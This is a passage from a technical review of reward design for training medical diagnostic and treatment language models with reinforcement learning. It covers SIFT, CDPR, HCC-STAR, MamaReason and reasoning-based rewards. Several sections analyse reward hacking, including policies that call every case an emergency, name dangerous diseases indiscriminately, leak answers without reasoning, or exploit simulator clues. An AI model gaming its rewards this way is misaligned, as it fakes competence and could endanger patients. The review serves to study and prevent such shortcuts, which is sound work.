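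Li, Shung and Stadie tie evidence to the diagnosis in much the same way, but they weigh findings by importance. Before training, a language model that knows the diagnosis gives every fact in the patient's record a score from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). Let C be the share of the total score that the agent uncovers. The reward, which they call SIFT, is

D × (αC + β) + ηC − λ × (steps used / steps allowed)

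With η = 0, important findings earn credit only after a correct diagnosis. With a positive η, such as the tested value of 0.2, they also earn some credit after a wrong one. Rewarding the agent instead for the share of all facts it uncovered, important or not, led it to uncover more of the record but also more irrelevant facts.

SIFT raised accuracy on rare diseases from 34.9% to 39.5% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.8% to 42.4% for Kimi-K2.5. The test set has only 81 cases, so each gain is about four more correct diagnoses. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so it is unclear how much rewarding the diagnosis alone would have raised accuracy.

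### Comparing a test with its alternatives

Peng and colleagues ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their method, CDPR, first finds points where the policy is uncertain about what to do next, by sampling several next actions and measuring how much they vary. The entropy credit of the simulated clinics instead uses uncertainty about which disease the patient has. At each uncertain point, CDPR takes up to four actions that are likely under the policy and runs each one forward four times, stopping when the agent names a disease or after three steps. Each continuation gets a utility of 1 for a correct diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one, minus the penalties for tests, price and unavailable requests described earlier.

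The credit for the action the agent actually took is its average utility minus the average over the candidates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's electrocardiogram suggests a heart attack and the policy can choose a CT scan, a troponin test or an immediate diagnosis of heart attack. The scan leads to the correct diagnosis in three of four continuations and carries a penalty of 0.10, for a utility of 0.65. The troponin test does so in one of four, with a penalty of 0.05, for a utility of 0.20. The immediate diagnosis has a utility of 0. Subtracting the average utility of 0.28 gives the scan a credit of +0.37, the troponin test −0.08 and the immediate diagnosis −0.28. The same calculation thus penalizes both a premature guess and a wasteful test. Li, Wan and colleagues compare questions to a patient in a similar way, but they use the probability of the correct diagnosis after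 one answer instead of following the conversation to its end.

Playing out alternatives takes a lot of compute, so CDPR reuses the rollouts that GRPO has already sampled whenever two of them reach the same point and then diverge. CDPR adds up the credits in each rollout and includes half of the sum in the rollout's total reward, and GRPO then compares whole rollouts as usual. This makes the credit somewhat less precise, because a good test also raises the score of a bad one in the same conversation.

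The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 23,377 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records, with prices from the US government's fee schedules. On 750 other cases from the same database, the results were:

| Training | Correct diagnosis | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| CDPR | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
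| CDPR without the charge per test | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| CDPR without the charge for price | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| CDPR without the charge for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.85 | $62.50 |

The first two rows differ in both the comparison of actions and the charges, since the plain version has neither. The savings might come from the charges alone, which could be tested by running ordinary GRPO with the same charges. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain by the charges alone, because most of it remains when any one charge is removed.

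On records from other hospitals, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 59.1% on a Chinese benchmark but only from 29.4% to 30.1% on a private set of inpatients, while costs fell by about half on both. DiagAgent-14B, a larger diagnostic agent, reached 34.2% on the private set, but its tests cost $263 per case, compared with $17 for CDPR. Peng and colleagues suggest that these inpatients are more complex and that diagnosing them depends on combining several kinds of examination. A penalty on tests that suits ordinary cases can be too high for these patients.

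### Good testing or hindsight?

All of these rewards use the correct diagnosis to judge a test, but neither a doctor nor the agent knows the diagnosis when choosing one. This hindsight is less of a problem than it first appears, because the agent sees many patients in training who look alike when it must decide, and it can only learn what works for them on average.

Imagine 100 patients with the same chest pain and the same electrocardiogram, of whom 10 have a dissection and 90 a heart attack. A scan always tells the two apart and costs 0.05. Diagnosing a heart attack without scanning averages 0.90, and scanning first averages 0.95. In hindsight the scan was wasted on 90 patients, yet the reward teaches the agent to order it. If only 3 of the 100 had a dissection, skipping the scan would win by 0.97 to 0.95. (A reward that counts every wrong diagnosis equally would then accept three missed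 dissections, so the mistake would lie in how it values errors.)

This averaging works only if the training cases resemble the patients the agent will later see. Doctors publish case reports because the cases are unusual. If 30 of 100 such reports describe a dissection, scanning earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.70 for not scanning, and an agent trained on them will scan far too many ordinary patients. *MedAction*, *TrustMed-RL* and the rare-disease part of SIFT all rely on published cases. The hospital records behind CDPR are closer to everyday practice, though they come from patients ill enough for emergency or intensive care.

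The distance condition can also reward an uninformative test more than a good one, even on average. Suppose each counted test is worth 0.20. A test that never changes the agent's diagnosis always earns the full 0.20, while a good test that misleads in one patient out of ten earns nothing in those patients and averages 0.18. The diagnosis reward makes up the difference if the good test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 2 percentage points, which most useful tests would. On a case that the agent never solves, nothing makes up the difference, so the uninformative test remains the better choice.

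The methods differ in how they treat tests that rule out a danger. Before giving a heart attack patient a clot-dissolving drug, a doctor may have to rule out an aortic dissection, even though a normal scan of the aorta does not change the diagnosis. *MedAction* rewards the scan if the report mentions it, while CDPR tends to penalize it as a test without a benefit. SIFT scores a fact by how much it helps to establish the final diagnosis, so a finding that excludes another disease would probably get a low score.

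The simulators can also give away the diagnosis. In *MedAction*, a test is available only if the original doctors ordered it and thought it worth reporting, so its availability is a clue. The prompt behind most of the training examples instructed the model to consider other diagnoses when a test was unavailable. That is sensible in the simulator but dangerous in a hospital, where a test may be unavailable because the scanner is busy.

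The simulator that Li, Shung and Stadie use has access to the diagnosis and can invent a test result when the patient's record has none. For example, the record of a patient who had swallowed mercury contained only a urine measurement. In 16 runs in which the agent asked for a blood level, the simulator made up values that differed by a factor of up to about 100. A reward for uncovering facts cannot teach an agent which tests to trust if the results come from a model that already has the diagnosis.

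Doctors can judge the choice of a test at the time it is made, which provides a check independent of the reward. Peng and colleagues had three physicians rate 300 decisions without knowing which model had made them. CDPR averaged 4.7 out of 5 for how much its choice would advance the diagnosis, and the next best model averaged 4.0. The ratings are good evidence that a reward based on known answers can train a model to choose tests that doctors find sensible. They do not show that comparing alternatives was responsible, because none of the other four systems was the same model trained on the diagnosis alone.

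## Should treatment advice earn credit when the diagnosis is wrong?

Making reward depend on a correct diagnosis is easier to defend for treatment than for tests, because treatment should follow from the diagnosis. A brief literature search found no medical system that rewards treatment, triage or severity only when the diagnosis is correct, and no experiment that compares such a reward with an additive one. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

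The nearest comparison is in *MedAction*, where the conditional credit was for tests. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which evaluates language models as clinicians, describes two GRPO runs that differ only in the reward. One rewards only the diagnosis. The other uses a weighted reward that also covers other parts of the clinician's work, including partial credit for asking the questions the case requires. Comparing these runs can show whether the extra credit helps, but not whether it should depend on the diagnosis.

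The preparation for these runs did use an all-or-nothing condition. The researchers first trained the model on example conversations, keeping only those that reached the right diagnosis, used every required tool, asked every essential question and specified the actions in detail. These examples came from 187 of the 283 training tasks, so about a third of the tasks contributed none, much as a hard case contributes nothing under a strict reward.

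### How current systems divide the reward

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model called HCC-STAR for patients with the most common type of liver cancer. It determines the stage of the disease, ranks the possible treatments and estimates how long the patient will live. Every patient already has the diagnosis, so staging is the upstream step. The reward is a plain sum:

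staging + format + treatment + survival + length

Survival counts for up to 2 points and each of the others for up to 1. The staging score is the share of nine attributes that the model gets right, including the patient's general fitness, liver function, the number and size of the tumours, growth into blood vessels, and the stage under three different systems. In the treatment score, acceptable treatments count for more when the model lists them higher. An acceptable treatment in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), and the program divides the total by the highest possible total. If surgery and ablation (destroying the tumour in place) are both acceptable and the model lists surgery, transplant and ablation in that order, it scores (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or 0.92.

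A model can get the staging wrong and still earn all of the later credit. Suppose it overlooks that a tumour has grown into the main vein of the liver. It gets that attribute and all three stages wrong and loses 4/9 of a point, but it can still earn the full point for treatment. In practice the model will often lose more, because treatment guidelines are based largely on stage. It might, for instance, recommend blocking the tumour's artery, which Cui and colleagues consider inappropriate for such a patient.

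HCC-STAR recommended treatments more accurately than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two clinical guidelines on records from 12 Chinese hospitals. In a small comparison with doctors on 60 hand-picked cases, its first choice agreed with a panel of specialists 79% of the time, compared with 63% for three residents, 67% for four attending physicians and 70% for the best of the other language models. When the doctors saw its advice, the residents' accuracy rose to 73%. The attending physicians decided in less than half the time, but their accuracy fell slightly, to 63%.

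Specialists also rated HCC-STAR's reasoning as more complete than that of two other models. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the staging credit, which checks many of the same items as the specialists' questionnaire. That is plausible, but their comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning cannot confirm it, because it tests all the rewards together.

Cui and colleagues also estimate that median survival would be 51 months if patients followed the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under the two guidelines. For each patient who had received a different treatment, they substituted the survival of a patient who had received the recommended one. Surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so this method can overstate survival under any model that often recommends surgery. They treat the result as a hypothesis for further study.

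*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* also starts from a known diagnosis. Its judge gives 0 to 5 points each for the information the model gathered, the drug regimen it chose and its reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for a badly formed request and minus 0.4 for failing to recommend a treatment within five turns. A model that gathers information poorly can still earn credit for the regimen.

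The researchers point out that this sum can be the same for a rollout with thorough information gathering and the wrong regimen as for one with careless information gathering and the right regimen, in which case GRPO gives both the same advantage. They therefore also tried GDPO, a variant that calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds the advantages. Suppose four rollouts have equal scores for reasoning, and their scores for information and regimen are 5 and 1, 1 and 5, 1 and 5, and 1 and 1. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.58. Before rescaling across the whole batch, GDPO gives the first rollout +0.73 and the next two +0.42, because good information gathering is rarer in this group than a right regimen. GDPO improves on the plain sum by separating the two kinds of success, but it still reinforces a right regimen that follows careless information gathering,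 because it doesn't make credit for the regimen depend on the information score.

On 142 test patients, an 8-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 with GRPO and to 0.61 with GDPO. With GDPO, the regimen score improved most, from 1.9 to 3.5, while the information score rose from 2.1 to 3.0. GDPO also did better than GRPO with a second model but slightly worse with a third, and the researchers trained each combination only once. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.51. About two thirds of the gap between it and the GDPO model comes from the 0.4 penalty for failing to finish, which GPT-5.2 received in 17% of its attempts. Four oncologists who worked through 34 of the cases scored only 2.9 out of 5 for the regimen, so much of the regimen score measures agreement with one doctor's choice.

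Of these systems, MamaReason covers the most of the clinical chain. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, trained a 31-billion-parameter model on 1,000 written cases from maternal and child health. The reward is

D/3 + 5F/18 + U/6 + 2M/9

where D scores the diagnosis, F the critical findings, U the urgency and M the management. A wrong diagnosis blocks nothing, so a rollout that names the wrong disease can still earn two thirds of the full reward. The same is true of the colon cancer planner if the information score is 0. In HCC-STAR, a rollout with all nine staging attributes wrong can still earn five sixths.

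The urgency score is 1 for the correct level (routine, urgent or emergency), 0.30 for a level one step too high and −1 for calling an emergency routine. Other errors score 0. The −1 penalty protects patients less than its size suggests. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency and otherwise needs only routine care. Calling the case routine earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while "urgent" earns 0.24 and "emergency" earns 0.20. For such a patient, "emergency" becomes the best answer only when its probability exceeds one in three. The mix of training cases, however, rewards calling emergencies. It contains 571 emergencies, 397 urgent cases and 32 routine ones, so a policy that called every case an emergency without reading it would average 0.69 for urgency.

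Adewuyi and colleagues report results only for the diagnosis, so the effect of the urgency and management credit is unknown. Their test set, MamaBench, has 217 pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses, and a pair counts only if the model diagnoses both cases correctly. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 52.1% to 53.5% when it answered directly, and from 60.8% to 63.6% when it reasoned first. The larger gain is six pairs in a single training run.

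### Better scores and less popular advice

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose reward left out the initial diagnosis, which doctors write as free text. The 8-billion-parameter model reads a patient's record and gives the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the method of assisted reproduction, the regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting dose of the hormone. The researchers first trained it on examples from a set of 8,201 patient records and then used GRPO. The reward weighted the method and the regimen at 0.3 each and the type and the dose at 0.2 each.

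The table compares the model before and after GRPO. The average covers type, method and regimen. The clinicians rated answers to 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer.

| Measure | Supervised training only | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Method of assisted reproduction | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Initial diagnosis, fully correct | 16.1% | 20.3% |
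| Clinicians' rating of the diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Clinicians' rating of the reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Clinicians' rating of feasibility | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with invented content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy of the four methods that Liu and colleagues compared, but the clinicians preferred the supervised model about twice as often as GRPO. In the remaining 22.7% of cases, they chose the treating doctors' answer. Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between accuracy and preference an alignment paradox and conclude that clinicians do not necessarily trust a more accurate model.

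The accuracy gap in the paradox is less than half a point, which could easily be chance with about 820 test patients. The GRPO model also had extra training on difficult cases, which the researchers selected after running the supervised model on both the training and test records. If any test cases ended up in that training, they inflated the model's accuracy. The clinicians' preference is much clearer, although the differences in their ratings are modest.

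This study does not support coupling treatment credit to a correct diagnosis. The initial diagnosis improved without earning any reward, and the clinicians rated the two models' diagnoses almost equally. They rated the reasoning and the feasibility of the plan lower after GRPO, but withholding treatment credit after a wrong diagnosis would not obviously have improved either.

### A right treatment that fails on the next patient

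The best argument for coupling is that a treatment can be right by luck. MamaBench includes a pair of cases about newborns who were slow to pass their first stool. One, a three-day-old, has passed nothing, feeds poorly and has a swollen, tense abdomen. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells needed to move its contents. The other, a two-day-old, has passed stool after mild treatment and feeds well. The diagnosis is a meconium plug, a temporary blockage.

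Suppose a rollout diagnoses a plug in the sicker baby, who has Hirschsprung's disease, and recommends washing out the bowel. A washout can relieve either condition, so the checker accepts the treatment and an additive reward gives credit for it. But Hirschsprung's disease usually needs an operation and can lead to a dangerous bowel infection. A model that has learned to diagnose a plug in such babies may recommend sending the next one home as soon as the washout works. A coupled reward would give this rollout no credit because its diagnosis is wrong.

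Comparing similar patients often exposes a model's errors. After reinforcement learning and with reasoning, MamaReason diagnosed the first patient correctly in 180 of the 217 pairs, but misdiagnosed the second in 23% of those 180. These figures measure only diagnosis, not how often the treatment would also have been wrong.

This argument matters less when the reward checks more of the treatment. If the reference plan for the sicker baby includes a biopsy and a referral to a surgeon, a rollout that recommends only a washout already loses management credit, so coupling adds less. Coupling matters more when the check is lenient, as in MamaReason's management score, which gives full marks on the actions once a rollout matches half of the reference actions.

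Before choosing a reward, developers could measure how often a model recommends the right treatment after a wrong diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* records which requirements the model met in every rollout, regardless of the reward used, and developers could record treatment the same way. A clinician could then read a sample of the rollouts with a wrong diagnosis and the right treatment, and judge how many of those treatments would have harmed a slightly different patient.

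### When withholding credit teaches the wrong lesson

Some treatments work for several diseases. Suppose a patient has a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness because a clot has travelled from her leg to her lung. The reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, but the model names only the clot in the leg and recommends a blood-thinning drug. Doctors usually give such drugs for both conditions, so the same advice would also suit other patients with either one. The model should learn to recognize the embolism, which can require closer monitoring or stronger treatment, but it already loses the diagnosis credit for missing it. If it lost the treatment credit too, it would earn no more for recommending the blood thinner than for recommending a useless painkiller.

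The same problem arises with staging. If a model gets each of HCC-STAR's nine attributes right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all nine right in 39% of attempts. A strict gate would withhold treatment credit from the other 61%, including attempts with a single error that didn't affect the treatment. Real errors tend to occur together, so fewer attempts would lose credit, but the gate would still penalize trivial and dangerous errors equally.

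Doctors also treat some emergencies before they know the cause. In one MamaBench case, a woman bled heavily after childbirth because her blood did not clot properly. MamaReason's reasoning included the clotting problem, but its final answer was only "postpartum hemorrhage", and the evaluator marked this wrong. A coupled reward that used this evaluator would give no credit for advice to call for help, replace lost blood and give drugs to make the womb contract, although doctors would begin with such measures while they looked for the cause. She needs treatment for the clotting problem a little later, and it is reasonable to make credit for that treatment, but not for the first measures, depend on the full diagnosis.

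The third objection concerns advice to seek more help. Suppose a pregnant woman has severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder with high blood pressure that can cause pain in the upper abdomen. One rollout diagnoses gallstones and sends her to hospital as an emergency. Three others diagnose indigestion and send her home with an antacid. Under the coupled reward all four get 0, so the group provides no training signal. Yet at the hospital somebody will measure her blood pressure, whereas she may die if she is sent home. An additive reward would give the first rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. It would also reinforce the diagnosis of gallstones, but that seems acceptable in a group with no correct diagnosis.

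### Looser conditions

A designer can loosen the condition instead of dropping it. One option is to require only that the disease the model names call for the same treatment as the true one. Another is to require only that the two diseases be equally dangerous. A third keeps the strict condition for specific treatments but exempts safety actions, such as sending a patient to hospital. The table shows whether the advice would earn credit under each rule in the four cases.

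| Advice after the wrong diagnosis | Same treatment | Same danger | Safety actions exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washout for Hirschsprung's disease, called a plug | No | No | No |
| Blood thinner for a clot in the lung, called a clot in the leg | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| First response to bleeding, cause not named | Yes, for the shared steps | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency transfer for pre-eclampsia, called gallstones | No | Doubtful | Yes |

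Combining the same-treatment rule with an exemption for safety actions handles all four cases well, which no single rule does. The combination gives credit for everything except the lucky washout.

The same-treatment rule takes work to build. The ICD's chapters are a poor substitute because they group heart attack with aortic dissection, which needs different treatment. MamaReason's training cases cover 111 conditions, which make 6,105 pairs to compare. Clinicians could save effort by grouping the conditions by treatment, but they would have to consider the whole treatment plan. If they compared only the first step, Hirschsprung's disease and a meconium plug would count as the same, and a model that confused the two would again earn credit for recommending a washout.

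The danger rule is easier to build but also easier to exploit. A policy that named some life-threatening disease for every patient would meet the condition in all 571 emergencies among MamaReason's 1,000 training cases. It could then earn credit by recommending a first response that suits most emergencies.

Exempting safety actions can also bring back a shortcut. In the earlier example of a policy that admits everyone, admission was the only management. Exempting it without a penalty for false alarms would restore the additive reward and put that policy back in the lead. The designer therefore has to decide what a false alarm should cost. Suppose that sending a true emergency to hospital earns 0.20, missing one loses 0.18 and a false alarm loses 0.02. If p is the chance of an emergency, sending the patient in earns more on average when

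0.20p − 0.02(1 − p) > −0.18p

which is true whenever p is above 5%. By comparison, the threshold under MamaReason's urgency score was 33%.

GRPO can undo this choice of credits and penalties. If 10 of 100 patients who look alike have an emergency, the risk is 10% and the policy should send them all to hospital. But when the rollouts for each patient differ only in whether they do so, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the credits and penalties, as it did with the capped bonus. Ten groups then push the policy towards sending patients in and 90 push it equally hard the other way, so it learns to keep them at home. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, each of the ten emergencies pushes 19 times as hard as a false alarm (0.38 against 0.02), so the total push is 190 towards hospital and 90 towards home. A designer who exempts safety actions should therefore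 leave out the division, as Chambon and colleagues did in their programming experiments.

Once the policy sends every patient with a given complaint to hospital, all the rollouts in a group earn the same safety credit, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it. Their rewards can then differ only in the credit for the diagnosis and the treatment that depends on it, so the exemption does not stop the policy from learning to diagnose.

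*TrustMed-RL* lets its agent decline to diagnose a case that lies outside its knowledge. To prevent indiscriminate caution, the researchers gave credit for declining only on cases they had assigned to that category in advance. Assigning cases this way is straightforward in a simulator. With hospital records, a clinician would have to judge whether sending each patient in was right given what the doctors knew at the time.

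## Should the written reasoning be rewarded as well as the diagnosis?

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, and most of the rewards described so far ignore that text. Training still changes it, because GRPO makes every token of a high-scoring rollout more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. A designer can add a reward for the reasoning, but checking an argument is much harder than comparing two disease names.

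### A right diagnosis after a wrong argument

Suppose the patient with the torn aorta has a different blood pressure in each arm, a typical sign of dissection, and an electrocardiogram that suggests a heart attack. Rollout A cites the blood pressures and diagnoses dissection. Rollout B wrongly states that the electrocardiogram is normal and diagnoses dissection on that basis. Rollout C cites the blood pressures correctly but diagnoses a heart attack. Rollout D also wrongly states that the electrocardiogram is normal, and it diagnoses acid reflux.

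B may have recognized the disease from other details and explained it badly, or it may have guessed. On a four-option exam question, a random choice is right a quarter of the time, whatever text comes before it.

Suppose a checker scores the text at 0.8 for A and C and at 0.6 for B and D. The gap is small because measures of wording similarity tend to give fairly high scores to any text about the right patient. The table shows each reward with its advantage in brackets.

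| Rollout | Answer only | Answer + text | Answer × text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right diagnosis, sound text | 1 (+1.00) | 1.8 (+1.18) | 0.8 (+1.26) |
| B: right diagnosis, unsound text | 1 (+1.00) | 1.6 (+0.78) | 0.6 (+0.70) |
| C: wrong diagnosis, mostly sound text | 0 (−1.00) | 0.8 (−0.78) | 0 (−0.98) |
| D: wrong diagnosis, unsound text | 0 (−1.00) | 0.6 (−1.18) | 0 (−0.98) |

All three rewards reinforce B. Multiplying would discourage B only if the checker scored its text below 0.27. Adding would still reinforce B even if the checker scored the text of both B and D at zero, because B would score 1 against a group average of 0.9.

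Even a perfect check of the text would not show whether the written reasoning led to the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it is true to the patient's findings and to medical knowledge, but they also use the word for reasoning that reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, points out that an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. A reward based only on the text can at best encourage faithfulness in the first sense.

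### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

The simplest text reward checks that there is some reasoning at all. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on medical exam questions. The instructions told the models to put their reasoning in one marked section and the letter of their answer in another. Some outputs had nothing in the reasoning section except the answer, for instance that eye drops were the best treatment. Others had the reasoning in front of the marked section. The reward was

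correctness − 0.5 × answer leak − 0.3 × misplaced text

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a wrong one in the wrong format. To detect a leaked answer in the reasoning section, the program turns the section into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals their similarity. A fixed penalty for misplaced text applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

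Under this reward, even at the maximum similarity of 1, a correct guess without reasoning earns 0.5, while a wrong answer after careful reasoning earns 0. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule for a model that diagnoses patients from clinical records. A correct diagnosis earned 1, a wrong one earned 0.1, and a diagnosis without prior reasoning earned 0 even if it was correct. This rule removes the incentive to omit reasoning, but the reward does not depend on the reasoning's quality. The paper reports how well the model diagnosed but gives no separate measure of its reasoning.

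The penalties worked consistently for only one of the two models that Tarek and Beheshti trained. Adding them cut the Qwen model's share of evasive answers from 23% to 5% on the exam questions and from 45% to 20% on a different set of health questions. The Llama model's share fell from 11% to 6% on the exam questions but rose from 32% to 36% on the health questions.

These figures come from the same detectors that set the penalties, so a model could also improve them by padding its text until it no longer resembled the stock phrases. The independent evidence is weak. Two language models rated the answers, but their ratings of reasoning quality were practically uncorrelated. In a survey, 15 people preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the untrained model's, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training. The survey's statistics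 are also inconsistent, because a preference of more than five to one among 150 choices would give a much larger test statistic than the one reported.

### Similarity to reference reasoning

A more demanding reward compares the text with a good example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, an 8-billion-parameter model decides whether a scan is usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually inappropriate for a given condition. The American College of Radiology publishes expert ratings with justifications, which a language model condensed into short factual claims. Apart from a point for format, the reward is

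C × (1/N) × Σ best match for each expert claim

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of expert claims. The best match is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of that claim and the embedding of any sentence the model wrote (identical sentences score 1). If there are two claims with best matches of 0.9 and 0.7, a correct answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.

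The formula has no term for the model's remaining sentences, so it doesn't penalize the model for adding a false statement. It also matches each sentence by general meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that such measures can overlook logical errors. For example, a measure of this kind could treat "this patient needs a scan" and "this patient does not need a scan" as similar because they share most of their words and their topic.

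GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes another problem. Once the policy answers a question correctly every time, the rewards for its rollouts differ only by how closely each one resembles the expert's text. If one rollout scores 0.82 and the other seven score 0.80, the first still gets the full advantage of +2.65. Training therefore pushes the policy at full strength towards the expert's phrasing on questions it already answers correctly.

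The researchers scored the trained models' reasoning from 0 to 10 for agreement with the experts. A model trained with rewards for answers and format alone scored 5.64. Giving it summaries of the studies the experts had cited, with the same reward, raised the score to 7.28. The similarity reward raised it only slightly further, to 7.67, so most of the improvement came from giving the model evidence. The scoring used the same kind of expert text as the similarity reward, so it does not measure reasoning independently.

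Another version of the model used a language model to score the reasoning, and added this score to the reward for the answer instead of multiplying the two. It predicted the experts' ratings about as well as the multiplied version, with no statistically significant difference. This is the study's closest comparison of adding and multiplying, but the two versions also scored the reasoning by different methods. Training with the language model judge took 1.8 times as long as training the simplest version, compared with 1.3 times with embeddings.

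Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, also took the order of the steps into account. Their 3-billion-parameter model answers questions about medical images, such as whether the heart is enlarged. The reward is a sum:

format + correct answer + exp(−d)

Here d measures how far the model's steps are from those in a reference chain of reasoning. Dynamic time warping lines up the two sequences in order, allowing one step to match several, and adds up the distances between the embeddings of matched steps. The program then divides the total by the number of reference steps. A perfect match gives d = 0 and a reward of 1, while d = 0.5 gives 0.61 and d = 1 gives 0.37. Unlike in the imaging study, every step the model writes is matched to a reference step, which penalizes padding but also useful observations that the reference lacks.

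Models rather than experts wrote these references. Two models that can read images proposed the steps, and DeepSeek-R1 discarded those it judged wrong. DeepSeek-R1 processes only text, so it could not compare a description with the image. One published reference concerns a scan in which part of the right lung's upper lobe has slipped out of place. The text describes the lower part of the lung as displaced, then reaches the correct option mainly by ruling out the others. A policy that imitates this reference learns to misdescribe the image even when it gives the correct answer.

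The similarity reward improved answers on all six sets of questions, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Gulluk and Gevaert report scores only for the final answers, and it is unclear whether better reasoning caused the gain. The sequence includes the final answer as its last step, so a wrong answer worded much like the right one earns partial credit. Leaving that step out of the comparison would show how much the reasoning contributes.

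### Scoring the evidence behind the answer

A reward can avoid the problem of wording by scoring which evidence the model used. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* does this for a genetics task in which experts rate how firmly published research links a gene to a disease, on a five-level scale from "no known relationship" to "definitive". The policy reads paper abstracts and sends the papers to helper programs, each of which looks for one kind of experimental evidence, such as results in animals.

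The outcome part of the reward is 4 × (1 − e/2), where e is the number of levels by which the classification is wrong. The process part is

8s³ − 4 − 0.5n

where s is the F1 score of the requests to the helpers, compared with the experts' records, and n is the number of malformed requests. Both parts range from −4 to 4 and count equally. Cubing s makes the process part strict, so that even an F1 of 0.8 earns only 0.1.

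This sum penalizes a lucky answer more than the sums described above do. If the two parts are averaged, a correct classification with no correct requests earns 0, while perfect requests followed by a classification two levels off earn 2. The drawback is that the policy can earn a good deal of reward for a wrong conclusion.

The researchers trained models of three sizes in two set-ups each, one with helpers and one in which a single model found the evidence itself. Rewarding only the classification raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model with helpers from 19.5% to 73.2%, but the share of cases in which it made exactly the right set of requests fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. In all six set-ups, the F1 score for the evidence found was lower than before training. The model may have learned which classifications are common, or how to infer them from the abstracts.

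With the process reward, the same model made exactly the right requests in 45.5% of cases and still classified 73.2% correctly (the paper's abstract gives 75.0%). The F1 score for the evidence rose from 0.39 to 0.52. In the version with helpers, the reward covers the requests but not what the helpers find, so this score is partly independent of the reward. Neither the reward nor the evaluation covers the explanations that the model and its helpers write, so the argument could be poor even when the papers are well chosen.

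Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, rewarded a model for connecting its conclusion to its analysis. Their method, which they call CRPO, trains a 3-billion-parameter model on exam questions with the reward

10 × correct answer + structure + 0.5 × consistency

Structure earns 1 point if the model writes a first impression, a systematic analysis and a conclusion in the required sections, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. Consistency is the share of tokens that are on task, which discourages the model from drifting into another language. The text can earn at most 2 of the 12 points. However, the answer's weight of 10 makes it the main influence on the advantages only when the five rollouts of a question include both right and wrong answers. When all five are right, or all five wrong, the text alone determines the advantages.

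Two other language models then counted the claims in each answer that were medically correct and relevant, and those that were unsupported. The table shows the averages for MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. "Examples" means that the model first learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
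| None | 6.4 | 0.69 | 42.0% |
| Answer and basic format | 6.9 | 1.21 | 50.4% |
| CRPO | 9.3 | 1.06 | 52.4% |
| Examples, then answer and basic format | 11.1 | 0.81 | 51.1% |
| Examples, then CRPO | 13.0 | 0.76 | 53.1% |

Rewarding correct answers made the model more accurate, but its text contained 75% more unsupported claims than before training. CRPO reduced their number only slightly but added many correct claims, so the ratio of unsupported to correct claims returned to about where it started. Training the model on examples first limited unsupported claims more than CRPO did.

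The judges applied different criteria from the reward, so this test is more independent than most. However, it counts correct claims, which favours longer answers. The CRPO model also didn't always have the advantage. On the hardest set of questions, after learning from examples, it made fewer correct claims than the model trained mainly on answers. Gu and colleagues say that human evaluation is needed.

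### Can sound reasoning emerge from answers alone?

*Beyond Distillation* (2025) argues for leaving the written reasoning unrewarded. It presents AlphaMed, two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that learned from 19,178 multiple-choice questions. A simple rule rewarded the models for choosing the right option, and they were not trained on examples of a stronger model's reasoning. On six sets of medical questions, they beat models with more elaborate training. On a particularly difficult set, AlphaMed also outperformed much larger systems of the time, including DeepSeek-V3. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability can emerge from such rewards alone.

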